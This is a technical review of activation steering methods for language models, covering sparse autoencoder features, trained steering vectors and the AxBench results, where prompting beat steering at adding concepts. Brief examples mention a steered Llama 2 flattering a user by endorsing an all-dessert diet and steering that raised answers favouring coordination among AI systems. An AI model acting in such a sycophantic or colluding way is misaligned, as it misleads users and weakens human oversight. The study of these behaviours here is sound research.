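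### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the features:

$$z = s(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the SAEs that Wu and colleagues used, the function $s$ sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat h$ plus a penalty on the number of active features. Training requires a lot of text but no labels. Researchers still have to identify which feature corresponds to carrots, usually by having a language model describe what activates each feature, and the SAE may not have a feature for the concept.

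Every feature $f$ has a row $d_f$ in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which can serve as a steering vector. One option is to add it, giving $h + \alpha d_f$. The other is clamping, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use. It sets the feature's activity to $\alpha$, runs the decoder, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, all the other terms cancel:

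$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

Clamping also adds a multiple of $d_f$, but the multiple depends on how active the feature already is. If the target is 100, clamping adds $70 d_f$ at a token where the feature's activation is 30, and $100 d_f$ where it is 0. Wu and colleagues found that adding a fixed multiple worked better on average, with an overall score of 0.165 compared with 0.088 for clamping.

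### Vectors trained on the output

All the directions so far come from activations on finished texts, and none of the methods checks during training what the model writes when the direction is added. The supervised steering vector does. It starts from the same loss as fine-tuning, but training adjusts only the vector $w$ and leaves the weights alone:

$$\min_w \; -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1};\; h \leftarrow h + w)$$

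The arrow means that the model adds $w$ to the activation at every token before computing these probabilities. The method needs requests paired with responses that express the concept, but it does not need texts that lack the concept.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed for *AXBENCH*, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to produce it. The detection score for a token is $h_i \cdot w$, or zero if that is negative. During training, the method averages the $k$ highest scores in the text and adds that multiple of $w$ to every token:

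$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \max(0,\, h_j \cdot w)\right) w$$

The loss is the fine-tuning loss under this change, plus a penalty on the detection scores outside the top $k$. A vector that doesn't respond to the concept adds almost nothing, so it can't make the example responses more likely. The penalty reduces the vector's response to everything else. At test time, Wu and colleagues add a fixed $\alpha v$ instead of a variable amount, as with DiffMean. Preparing 144 labelled examples and training on them costs less than a cent per concept.

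These trained vectors are close to fine-tuning, and the boundary between the two is partly a matter of convention. LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) trains a small linear map that edits activations, using the ordinary fine-tuning loss and leaving the weights fixed. It is activation steering by the definition used here, but Wu and colleagues count it among the fine-tuning baselines. This choice affects their main comparison, because LoReFT scored higher than LoRA on average. Steering can also be turned into a change to the weights. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that Linear AcT can be merged into the model's own linear layers, so that it adds no computation.

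### Why a direction that detects a concept may not produce it

The vector $\theta$ from a classifier can be good at detecting whether a text mentions carrots but work poorly when we add it to make a model write about them. In *AXBENCH*, Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their linear classifier (a "probe") had a mean AUROC of 0.940, but its vector scored only 0.098 out of 2 for steering. DiffMean and ReFT-r1 had similar AUROCs, 0.942 and 0.938, but scored 0.239 and 0.543 for steering.

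The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that adds it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The concept adds 1 to the first, and an unrelated property of size $n$ adds $10n$ to the first and $n$ to the second. Activations are then $(1 + 10n,\, n)$ with the concept and $(10n,\, n)$ without it. Subtracting ten times the second number from the first gives exactly 1 with the concept and 0 without it, so the direction $(1, -10)$ detects the concept perfectly. But adding a multiple of this direction mainly changes the second number, which the concept doesn't affect. The result is a combination that the model would hardly ever compute on real text, and it is hard to predict what later layers will do with it. The difference in means between activations with and without the concept is $(1, 0)$, provided $n$ has the same average in both sets, and this is the change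 that the concept makes.

Jørgensen and Hansen make a similar argument for steering with an SAE's decoder. The encoder detects a feature, so its weights may partly serve to cancel out other signals, while the decoder has to represent what the feature contributes.

A concept can also be easy to detect from signs that have little influence on what the model writes next. In *AXBENCH*, a classifier that used only word counts, not activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914. *Inference-Time Intervention* reports a gap of 40 percentage points between how accurately a classifier could identify true answers from LLaMA-7B's activations and how often the model gave them. When SAE features in *AXBENCH* were chosen by how well they detected a concept, their mean AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

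I wouldn't read the probe's score as a pure measure of this effect, though, because Wu and colleagues had limited computing power and chose the training settings for the probe, the supervised steering vector and ReFT-r1 by how well each detected concepts. Training on the output doesn't guarantee good steering either. The supervised steering vector had the lowest steering score of all, 0.026, possibly because training fits it at a particular length and the test then rescales it. ReFT-r1 did much better, even though its settings were chosen in the same way.

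### Adding, subtracting and projecting out

Given a unit vector $v$, one can add $\alpha v$ to an activation $h$, subtract $\alpha v$ from it, or project $v$ out. Projecting out removes the whole component of $h$ along $v$, leaving $h - (h \cdot v)v$.

Suppose again that activations have two numbers, and that they average $(3, 1)$ on texts with the concept and $(1, 1)$ on texts without it. The difference is $(2, 0)$, so $v = (1, 0)$. Here is what each operation does to two different activations:

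| Operation | Starting from (0.5, 2) | Starting from (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 4 | (4.5, 2) | (9, 2) |
| Subtract 4 | (−3.5, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Project out | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

For the activation that starts at 5, subtracting 4 brings the first number to the average for texts without the concept. The activation that starts at 0.5 was already below that average and needed no correction. Subtraction pushes it to −3.5, which is 4.5 below the concept-free average, although the averages with and without the concept are only 2 apart. This overshooting is a particular risk when removing a concept such as toxicity, because many of the tokens aren't toxic to begin with, and a fixed subtraction changes them as much as the toxic ones.

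Projection can't overshoot in this way, and it has no strength setting to choose. But it sets the first number to 0, which isn't a neutral value in general. The concept-free average here is 1, so moving the number to 1 would match ordinary text more closely. Projection at one layer also doesn't stop later layers from adding the concept back to the residual stream.

Some methods have a built-in safeguard. When Linear AcT removes a concept, it changes only values within the range seen on texts with the concept. If those values ran from 2 to 4 in the example, it would leave the 0.5 unchanged. Clamping an SAE feature to zero has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive. More generally, Wang and colleagues note that a single fixed direction can over- or under-correct individual inputs. Their method groups activations into clusters, matches each cluster that lacks the concept to one that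 has it, and picks the direction that suits the current input.

The effect of subtracting a vector also depends on the texts used to build it. The negative examples in CAA show the opposite behaviour, so subtracting the vector pushes the model towards that opposite. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector for sycophancy and asked Llama 2 about eating only dessert at every meal. The model called it a great idea when they added twice the vector, but declined to recommend the diet and explained why when they subtracted the same amount. Carrots have no obvious opposite, so it is much less clear what subtracting a large multiple of a "carrot" vector would do.

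Adding and subtracting a vector don't have symmetrical effects either. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average probability of answers that favoured coordinating with other AI systems was 0.22 without steering. Adding the vector raised it to 0.39, but subtracting it lowered it only to 0.20. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of sycophantic answers in the multiple-choice test, from 0.63 to 0.60.

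### Layers and token positions

Researchers usually find a layer by trying them all. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each vector at every layer and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. The best layer was about 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually 14 or 15 in the larger one. When they plotted the activations at each layer, texts with and without a behaviour began to form separate groups about a third of the way through the model, in one case quite suddenly at layer 10. A vector from an earlier layer would presumably capture little of the behaviour, while a change made near the end passes through only a few more layers before the output.

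Wu and colleagues used two layers in each model for which labelled SAEs were available, and didn't search for the best layer. DiffMean scored 1.7 to 2 times as high at the earlier layer as at the later one, so it might have scored higher if they had chosen a layer to suit it.

Studies also differ in which tokens they change, even when they use the same method:

| Method and study | Where the change is made | Tokens changed |
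|---|---|---|
| CAA, Panickssery and colleagues | One layer of the residual stream | All tokens after the prompt |
| CAA, Macocco and colleagues | Attention outputs in every layer | All newly generated tokens |
| ITI, *Inference-Time Intervention* | The $K$ most accurate attention heads | The last token at each step |
| ITI, Macocco and colleagues | Attention outputs | The last token at each step |
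| Linear AcT, Macocco and colleagues | Every normalisation layer | All tokens |
| DiffMean and ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | One layer of the residual stream | All tokens |

(Normalisation layers rescale activations between the other operations.) The two versions of CAA have little in common beyond the formula for the vector, so a poor result for CAA in the study by Macocco and colleagues doesn't necessarily apply to the original method.

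### Choosing the strength and generating text

If the steering strength is too low, the concept doesn't appear, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. Panickssery and colleagues first tried a wide range of multipliers, then narrowed it because large ones visibly damaged the text. *Inference-Time Intervention* offers no theory for the best value and recommends trial and error, with a higher strength for users who care more about avoiding falsehoods than about getting a helpful answer.

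Wu and colleagues searched systematically for $\alpha$. They set it to a "steering factor" multiplied by the largest activation seen for the concept. If that activation is 50, for example, a factor of 0.4 gives $\alpha = 20$. For each concept, they generated answers to ten requests at 14 factors. They picked the factor with the best overall score on five requests and reported its score on the other five.

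The split matters because the best of 14 noisy scores is partly due to luck, and testing the chosen factor on the other five requests corrects for that. But five answers per factor are very few, especially with such coarse scores, so the procedure must sometimes pick the wrong factor. With 500 concepts, it also takes 70,000 generated answers per method and layer, each with three ratings, while prompting and fine-tuning don't need this step.

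Jørgensen and Hansen tested each SAE feature with 20 requests and 20 strengths. They repeatedly used three quarters of the answers to choose a strength and the remaining quarter to score it, which should give steadier results. They write that *AXBENCH* used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for each concept.

Linear AcT was meant to make the search unnecessary. Its strength $\lambda$ mixes the original value with the mapped one:

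$$a \leftarrow (1 - \lambda)\,a + \lambda\, T(a)$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves the activations unchanged, and $\lambda = 1$ should make them match those of the target texts, so 1 is the natural setting. Rodríguez and colleagues got their best results at about 1, both for adding concepts and for reducing toxicity. When they replaced the fitted line with a plain shift in the average, the best strength for adding concepts rose to about 2.5. ITI needed a strength of about 5 to add concepts to a small Gemma model and 8 to reduce its toxicity, but only 3 to reduce toxicity in a Llama model.

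Once the strength is fixed, the model generates text as usual, with the change applied at every step. The sampling settings still affect the result. Many steering studies lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared, which hides repetition. Wu and colleagues left this penalty out because ordinary users don't normally apply one, and they used the default sampling settings. Macocco and colleagues also left it out, but they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 60% of the probability.

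## Adding a concept: the AxBench comparison

By 2024, researchers had many ways to build a steering vector, but no benchmark compared them with each other or with prompting and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues built *AxBench* to do this and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2025. Every method has to add the same concepts to answers to ordinary requests, and the same judge rates the results. Prompting did best on average, and fine-tuning also beat nearly all the steering methods, most of them by a wide margin.

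### The setup

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of SAE features, such as "terms related to apple trees". Google had trained SAEs on many layers of its Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote a short label for each feature after seeing texts that activate it, and the website Neuronpedia publishes these labels. Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion weights. They used two layers in each model and drew a separate list of 500 concepts for each layer.

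Every concept comes with 144 synthetic training examples, 72 with the concept and 72 without it. The two halves answer different requests. The methods make unequal use of this material:

- DiffMean, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 learn from all 144 examples.
- Full fine-tuning, LoRA and LoReFT learn only from the 72 examples that contain the concept.
- The SAE has no use for the examples, because its feature already exists.
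- Prompting needs only the label, which GPT-4o mini expands into an instruction.

AxBench tests each concept with ten requests from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of varied instructions for evaluating chatbots. The model answers each request in up to 128 tokens. AxBench combines the judge's three ratings into an overall score between 0 and 2, which is 0 if any rating is 0. For steering methods with an adjustable strength, it uses five of the requests to choose among 14 strengths and the other five to calculate the score.

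This gives 2,500 test answers for each method and layer. If a method's score varies across concepts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of its average over 500 concepts is $0.5/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.02$. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between methods could therefore easily be due to chance, but a difference of 0.1 is very unlikely to be.

### The scores

The table gives the average overall steering score for each method, followed by the scores for each model and layer. The last column is the average AUROC on a separate task, where the method only has to detect the concept in a text.

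| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (SFT) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
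| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.917 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.712 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |
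| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.912 |

Prompting has the best average, but it outperforms LoReFT only on the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, both methods average 0.71 over the two layers. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting averages 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77.

The average for full fine-tuning covers only Gemma-2-2B, the smaller model, so it isn't comparable with the other averages. On that model, full fine-tuning scores 0.68, LoRA 0.64 and ReFT-r1 0.57.

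Whether fine-tuning beats steering depends partly on how LoReFT is classified. Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning, but if it counts as steering, the best steering method came second overall and matched prompting on the smaller model. But LoReFT is a more complex intervention than a single steering vector. In a later study by some of the same researchers, it makes a rank-4 edit at each of four layers, and each edit depends on the activation it changes.

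Among the methods that add one fixed direction at one layer, only ReFT-r1 comes close to fine-tuning. DiffMean, the next best, scores less than half as much, with an average of 0.239. Because an answer scores either 0 or at least 1, at least 76% of the answers steered with DiffMean failed completely on at least one rating, as did at least 83% of those steered with the SAE.

Wu and colleagues also compared each method with the SAE concept by concept, counting a tie as half a win. Prompting won between 90% and 99% of these comparisons, depending on the model and layer. On average, LoReFT and full fine-tuning each won 89%, LoRA and ReFT-r1 each won about 82%, and DiffMean won 59%. (These rates come from the paper's table. Its running text gives different ones.)

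Many of the ties must be cases where both methods scored 0. At layer 20 of the smaller model, the supervised steering vector averaged 0.001, so it scored 0 on almost every concept. It still had a win rate of 32% against the SAE. A tie counts as half a win, and a method that always scores 0 can tie only when its opponent also scores 0. The SAE must therefore have failed on all five test requests for roughly 64% of the concepts at that layer. This helps explain why DiffMean's win rate is only 59% although its average score is almost one and a half times the SAE's.

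### Why a larger model helps prompting more than steering

Prompting scores about 50% higher on the larger model than on the smaller one (1.07 against 0.71). ReFT-r1 scores about the same on both models at the earlier layer (0.633 on the smaller and 0.630 on the larger), but at the later layer it scores lower on the larger model (0.401 against 0.509). The later layer is about three quarters of the way through both models, so a difference in relative depth is unlikely to explain the drop.

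Within the larger model, ReFT-r1's drop from 0.630 to 0.401 is mostly an effect of the layer, not of the different concept lists. Prompting doesn't depend on the layer, so its two scores for the same model differ only because of the lists and chance. The difference is 0.033 for the smaller model and 0.003 for the larger one, which suggests that the lists are about equally hard.

The most likely reason for prompting's gain is that it relies on abilities that improve with model size. The instruction can ask for something odd, such as working enjoyable experiences into an explanation of natural selection. The model then has to understand the instruction, find a place where the concept fits, and still answer the question. Larger models are usually better at all of this. ReFT-r1 adds the same vector to every token at a fixed strength, whatever the request is. The vector contains no information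 about where the concept would fit in the answer, so a more capable model can do little more with it.

This explanation fits the scores, but Wu and colleagues tested only two sizes from one family of models, and the other trained methods don't show a clear pattern. LoReFT did slightly better on the larger model and LoRA slightly worse. Macocco and colleagues provide the best additional evidence. They ran three other steering methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion weights, and also found that steering became less effective at adding concepts as the models got larger.

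Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest another cause in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. Developers usually finish training a chat model by rewarding the responses that people prefer, while the trained steering methods in *AXBENCH* only learn to make example texts more probable. A chat model would normally almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question, so the steering vector has to overcome a strong tendency not to mention it. A prompt avoids this conflict because, when the input asks for the bridge, people would prefer a response that mentions it.

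The training objective might explain part of the gap between single-vector methods and prompting, which suggests that better training could help without any change to the form of the intervention. It can't be the full explanation, because LoRA and LoReFT used the same text-prediction loss in *AXBENCH* and still beat every single-vector method on average.

### Good detectors and poor steering vectors

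The detection task uses new texts with and without the concept. Some of the texts without it are deliberately difficult, such as those that use a related word in a different sense. Each method scores every token, and the highest score is used for the whole text.

Like the linear probe, some other good detectors steer badly. The four best detectors (DiffMean, the probe, ReFT-r1 and prompting) are within 0.013 of each other on AUROC, but the highest steering score among them is about nine times the lowest. Across the nine methods with both scores, the Spearman correlation between the detection and steering rankings is only 0.33, which could easily be chance with so few methods.

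The methods that detect concepts poorly also steer poorly. The three with an AUROC below 0.75 (the SAE and the two based on principal components) all have steering scores below 0.17. A direction that barely responds to a concept is unlikely to produce it. Among methods that detect concepts well, however, differences in detection seem to be of little use for predicting how well they steer.

This matters for anyone who wants to choose a steering vector by measuring detection, which takes much less compute than generating text. In *AXBENCH*, that approach would have worked badly. DiffMean had the best AUROC, and the linear probe, at 0.940, would have looked like an equally good choice. These methods may be more useful for monitoring, where the goal is to notice a concept in text. DiffMean does that slightly better than prompting and needs no training beyond computing two averages.

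### Problems with the concepts and the SAEs

Many of the concept labels describe particular words or tokens more than ideas, because they summarise what the tokens that activate a feature have in common. This is also why a classifier that only counts words can detect most of the concepts. The results therefore apply mainly to adding certain kinds of words and topics, and are weaker evidence about abstract properties such as honesty or a consistent persona.

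Wrong labels also hurt the SAE much more than the other methods. Suppose a label reads "terms related to apple trees" but the feature responds to gardening in general. GPT-4o mini writes the training examples and the prompt from the label, so the other methods all target apple trees. The SAE method amplifies the gardening feature, and the judge gives it a lower score for failing to mention apple trees.

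Choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept should have corrected for mislabelling, but it didn't improve steering, only detection. Either mislabelling wasn't the main problem, or detection is the wrong way to choose a feature for steering. The results for the other methods make the second explanation quite plausible.

In another respect, the choice of concepts favours the SAE. Each concept comes from the label of an SAE feature, so if the label is accurate, the SAE has a feature for that concept. It may have none for a concept that a user picks freely.

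Jørgensen and Hansen checked how much these results depend on the labels. They repeated the SAE and prompting tests on Gemma-2-9B with 100 randomly chosen Neuronpedia labels, and got results largely consistent with the originals. They then matched features to tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". Both SAE steering and prompting did much better with these labels. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model may understand the plainer labels better. The low scores of both methods in *AXBENCH* are thus partly due to its labels, but prompting still did better overall.

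The SAEs may also have been handicapped on Gemma-2-2B, because Google trained them on the base model while *AXBENCH* steers the instruction-tuned version, whose activations may differ. For Gemma-2-9B, SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model were available. The mismatch probably made little difference, since the SAE averages 0.164 on the smaller model and 0.166 on the larger one. But the models also differ in size, so this comparison can't rule out an effect.

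### Problems with the fine-tuning and prompting baselines

Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, and only on Gemma-2-2B, because it takes a lot of compute. Under the same assumption as before, the standard error with 20 concepts is $0.5/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.11$, five times as large as with 500. Full fine-tuning's score of 0.68 on that model is therefore indistinguishable from LoRA's 0.64 or prompting's 0.71. It clearly does better than DiffMean, but its exact rank near the top of the table is uncertain.

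All the fine-tuning methods were trained only on examples that contain the concept. The unused half of the data might have helped them, perhaps by showing the normal style of the model's answers. But leaving it out may not have hurt their results much, because every answer in this test is supposed to contain the concept, as the training examples do. The missing examples would matter more if the model also had to leave the concept out of some answers.

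GPT-4o mini, a more capable model than Gemma-2-2B, wrote the instructions for prompting, so that method's score reflects how well GPT-4o mini writes prompts as well as how well Gemma follows them. GPT-4o mini also wrote the training examples containing the concept, so several of the other methods benefited from it too. The comparison by Macocco and colleagues suggests that an elaborate prompt isn't essential. They used short fixed templates, and prompting and fine-tuning still beat three steering methods at adding concepts and produced more fluent text.

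Even prompting, the winning method, scores well below the maximum of 2, averaging 0.894 overall and 1.07 on the larger model. The prompted answer about natural selection was rated 1 for concept and 2 for both instruction and fluency, which gives an overall score of 1.5. If every answer without a zero rating scored 1.5, prompting would have avoided a zero in about 71% of its answers on the larger model but in only 48% on the smaller one. Any answer without a zero rating scores at least 1, so more than a quarter of the prompted answers on the smaller model must have received a zero.

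Some of those failures may be errors by the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen found several texts in their own results that fully or almost fully matched the label but got a concept score of 0. They suspect the judge would do better if its instructions included worked examples. They also had Danish undergraduates rate some of the outputs. The students were somewhat more generous than GPT-4o mini on some of the ratings. The comparison showed no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another, but the trial was too small to settle this.

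### Whether prompting is a fair comparison

Jørgensen and Hansen write that the prompting baseline "can seem unfair", because developers trained the model to follow instructions. Prompting benefits from the extensive work Gemma 2's developers put into that training. A steering vector, made from a few dozen examples, has to change the behaviour of a model that nobody trained to respond to it.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone running a chatbot wants to know which method works on their model, which will almost always be instruction-tuned. Macocco and colleagues point out that these are the models most likely to need control. The instruction training is part of the product, so handicapping prompting to make up for it would give this person the wrong answer. *On representation steering*, a Stanford web page about steering research, advises researchers to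 always start with a simple prompting baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen largely accept the practical point. They expect prompting to remain hard to match, and they describe steering with SAE features as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

The objection is stronger if the question is whether directions in activation space can control what a model writes. Prompting's score shows how well developers have taught the model to follow instructions, so LoRA is a more informative comparison for that question. LoRA and ReFT-r1 both learn the concept from the same example texts, without any instruction in the input.

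Steering looks much better by that comparison. ReFT-r1 averages 0.543 and LoRA 0.615, and at layer 10 of the smaller model they are practically equal, at 0.633 and 0.637. Adding a single vector at a single layer can therefore do nearly as well as low-rank changes to the weights, at least on this task and at a suitable layer. DiffMean adds a vector at the same layer in the same way but scores 0.297, so the large difference between it and ReFT-r1 there comes from how each method finds its direction.

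## Base and instruction-tuned models respond differently to steering

*AXBENCH* tested only instruction-tuned models, so its scores can't show whether steering adds concepts poorly in all models or only in instruction-tuned ones. Macocco and colleagues ran the same methods on base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. Steering could add the concept to the base models' output, but it damaged the text, and it changed almost nothing in the instruction-tuned models' output. Other researchers have used similar vectors to change the output of instruction-tuned models, including two from this experiment, so the result depends a good deal on how the steering is set up.

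### The injection experiment

The four models were Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. The 60 concepts were ten everyday categories, such as vegetables, vehicles, organs and occupations, and five members of each. For example, the list includes "vegetable" along with carrot, corn, potato, pumpkin and tomato. These concepts are plainer than those in *AXBENCH*.

Macocco and colleagues had a model write the 400 example sentences for each concept, giving it a dictionary definition and telling it not to name specific types of the concept. They had Qwen3-14B write the hundred requests, each three to five words long. For every combination of concept, method and model, they drew requests at random and generated 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens. With five methods, eight models and 60 concepts, that makes 2.4 million texts. They mention judging only hundreds of thousands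 of examples, so the judge may have rated only some of the texts.

The methods were prompting with one of ten short templates, LoRA at rank 2, and three kinds of steering (ITI, CAA and Linear AcT). It is unclear how long the LoRA training ran, because the main text gives 30 steps and an appendix gives 30 epochs, or passes through all 400 training sentences. The two are equal only if every step uses all 400. With eight sentences per step, 30 epochs would take 1,500 steps, and 30 steps would cover only 240 sentences. Thirty epochs seems more likely, because Macocco and colleagues plotted the loss by epoch and stopped training once it levelled off.

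### Results on the two kinds of model

Most of the scores appear only in charts, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size. When a steering method got the concept into a base model's text, fluency and adherence to the request fell significantly, partly because the text became repetitive. CAA best balanced expression of the concept with fluency.

The three steering methods barely raised the concept scores of instruction-tuned models, and most outputs looked just like unsteered ones. When asked to "Imagine a world", an instruction-tuned model was much better at inventing one than its base version, but its answer left out the concept. Fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2 because the model was writing much as it does without steering.

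Macocco and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning did better than steering on both concept and fluency, and they do not limit this result to instruction-tuned models. This weakens the objection that prompting does better only because developers train models to follow instructions. A base model has had no such training, but a text that begins "You are an expert of carrots" is still likely to go on to mention carrots.

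### Instruction-tuned models can be steered

*AXBENCH* suggests that steering can work on instruction-tuned models, even if they resist it. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and DiffMean scored 0.297 at the same layer. DiffMean is much closer to the methods that Macocco and colleagues used.

To interpret that second number, we need an unsteered model's score, which Wu and colleagues don't include in their table. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, using 50 *AXBENCH* concepts and a different judge. Unsteered models scored between 0.15 and 0.17, because the concept sometimes turns up by chance or the judge scores leniently. If the original judge would have given similar scores, DiffMean's 0.297 is a real but modest effect, while the SAE's average of 0.165 is about what an unsteered model would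 score.

Xenos and colleagues also tested CAA and Linear AcT on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Macocco and colleagues had found so hard to move. They chose the strength separately for each concept:

| Condition on Qwen3-8B | Overall score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.15 |
| CAA | 0.41 |
| Linear AcT | 0.58 |
| Prompting | 1.05 |

Both methods clearly change this model's output, but both score far below prompting. Xenos and colleagues' prompt was a single sentence telling the model to focus on the concept throughout. The steering scores are probably a little too high, because Xenos and colleagues picked the strength that scored best on the evaluation requests themselves instead of using separate test requests, as *AXBENCH* did.

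*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful data on strength. The paper is mainly about a new way of pretraining models, but for comparison it also tests DiffMean at 12 strengths on three existing models, including the instruction-tuned SmolLM3-3B. The table shows the average concept score over 100 *AXBENCH* concepts, followed by a quality score (the harmonic mean of the instruction and fluency ratings). Both scores run from 0 to 2.

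| Condition | Pythia-2.8B, lightly tuned | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.28 / 1.44 | 0.29 / 1.77 | 0.29 / 1.71 |
| DiffMean, strength 0.2 | 0.50 / 1.01 | 0.31 / 1.78 | 0.32 / 1.67 |
| DiffMean, strength 0.4 | 0.82 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 1.77 | 0.34 / 1.59 |
| DiffMean, strength 0.8 | 0.93 / 0.12 | 0.44 / 1.62 | 0.61 / 1.10 |
| DiffMean, strength 1 | 0.96 / 0.09 | 0.61 / 1.47 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
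| DiffMean, strength 1.5 | 1.02 / 0.06 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.30 |
| LoRA | 0.89 / 1.38 | 1.03 / 1.68 | 0.95 / 1.63 |
| Prompting | 0.45 / 1.39 | 1.19 / 1.70 | 1.21 / 1.62 |

At a strength of 0.4, steering SmolLM3 looks like Macocco and colleagues' instruction-tuned result, with good text and hardly any more of the concept than without steering. At 1.5, it looks like their base-model result, with the concept present and the text badly degraded. One instruction-tuned model can thus produce both patterns, depending on the steering strength. Between these two strengths, the text gradually gets worse as the concept becomes more present, and DiffMean doesn't come close to matching prompting on both scores at any strength.

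Pythia-2.8B has no official instruction-tuned version, so Castillo and colleagues trained one for a single epoch on ordinary conversations. It is therefore closer to a base model than the other two models, and it responds to much weaker steering. Its concept score reaches 0.82 at a strength of 0.4, while SmolLM3 needs a strength of about 1 to match it. This fits the idea that heavy instruction tuning raises the strength a vector needs. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because Pythia also had far less pretraining and the same strength may not mean an equally large push in different models.

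Instruction tuning has the opposite effect on prompting, which scores only 0.45 for concept on Pythia but about 1.2 on the other two models. When Castillo and colleagues trained Pythia further on conversations that paired steering instructions with suitable replies, its prompting score rose to 1.61. Prompting's lead over steering therefore depends partly on how much a model has been trained on such instructions.

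### What might explain the difference

The experiments by Macocco and colleagues differ from the more successful ones in several ways. They computed vectors from activations instead of training them on the output, and they changed different parts of the network. They also don't describe a search for the best steering strength, although they recommend one for ITI and Linear AcT. Any explanation of their weaker results has to account for why the same methods worked on the base models.

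The gap between ReFT-r1 and DiffMean in *AXBENCH* shows that the method used to find the vector matters. *HyperSteer (2025)* goes further and trains a network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept. It matches prompting on *AXBENCH*, including on instruction-tuned models. These results show how much steering can improve, but they don't explain why instruction tuning weakens the simpler methods. Wu and colleagues didn't run ReFT-r1 on base models, where it might also have done better.

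Steering strength is the most plausible explanation for the CAA and ITI results. If an instruction-tuned model needs a vector two or three times as strong as its base version does, a strength that works on the base model will seem to fail on the instruction-tuned one. The sweep on SmolLM3 makes this quite believable, though it used DiffMean and had no base version for comparison.

This explanation is weaker for Linear AcT, whose natural strength is 1. Xenos and colleagues tried only values from 0 to 1, so if Macocco and colleagues used 1, the tuning can't have made the method any stronger. Lowering the strength could improve damaged text, but the outputs of Macocco and colleagues weren't damaged. Something else must then explain the better result on Qwen3-8B, perhaps the concepts or the example texts.

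No experiment varies only where in the network steering is applied. Macocco and colleagues applied CAA and ITI to the outputs of attention, using activations from only the last token of a text. Xenos and colleagues added their CAA vector to the residual stream at layer 21 and averaged activations over all the tokens. Any of these differences, or the tuned steering strength, could explain the better score for CAA.

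A missing chat template can't be the cause here. The template is the fixed layout of an instruction-tuned model's input, and the model may behave oddly without it. Macocco and colleagues used the template both when they trained their interventions and when they generated text, with the models' extended reasoning switched off. Wu and colleagues also put their training examples in the template.

The template could still contribute through the special marker that it normally puts at the end of a reply. If Macocco and colleagues included that marker, CAA and ITI used it as the last token instead of the end of a sentence about carrots, which might have given them a poorer vector. But Linear AcT, which averages over all tokens, also did badly. The template also makes the main comparison harder to interpret, because the instruction-tuned models differ from the base models in their input as well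 as in their weights. Giving the base models the same layout would show how much of the difference comes from the input.

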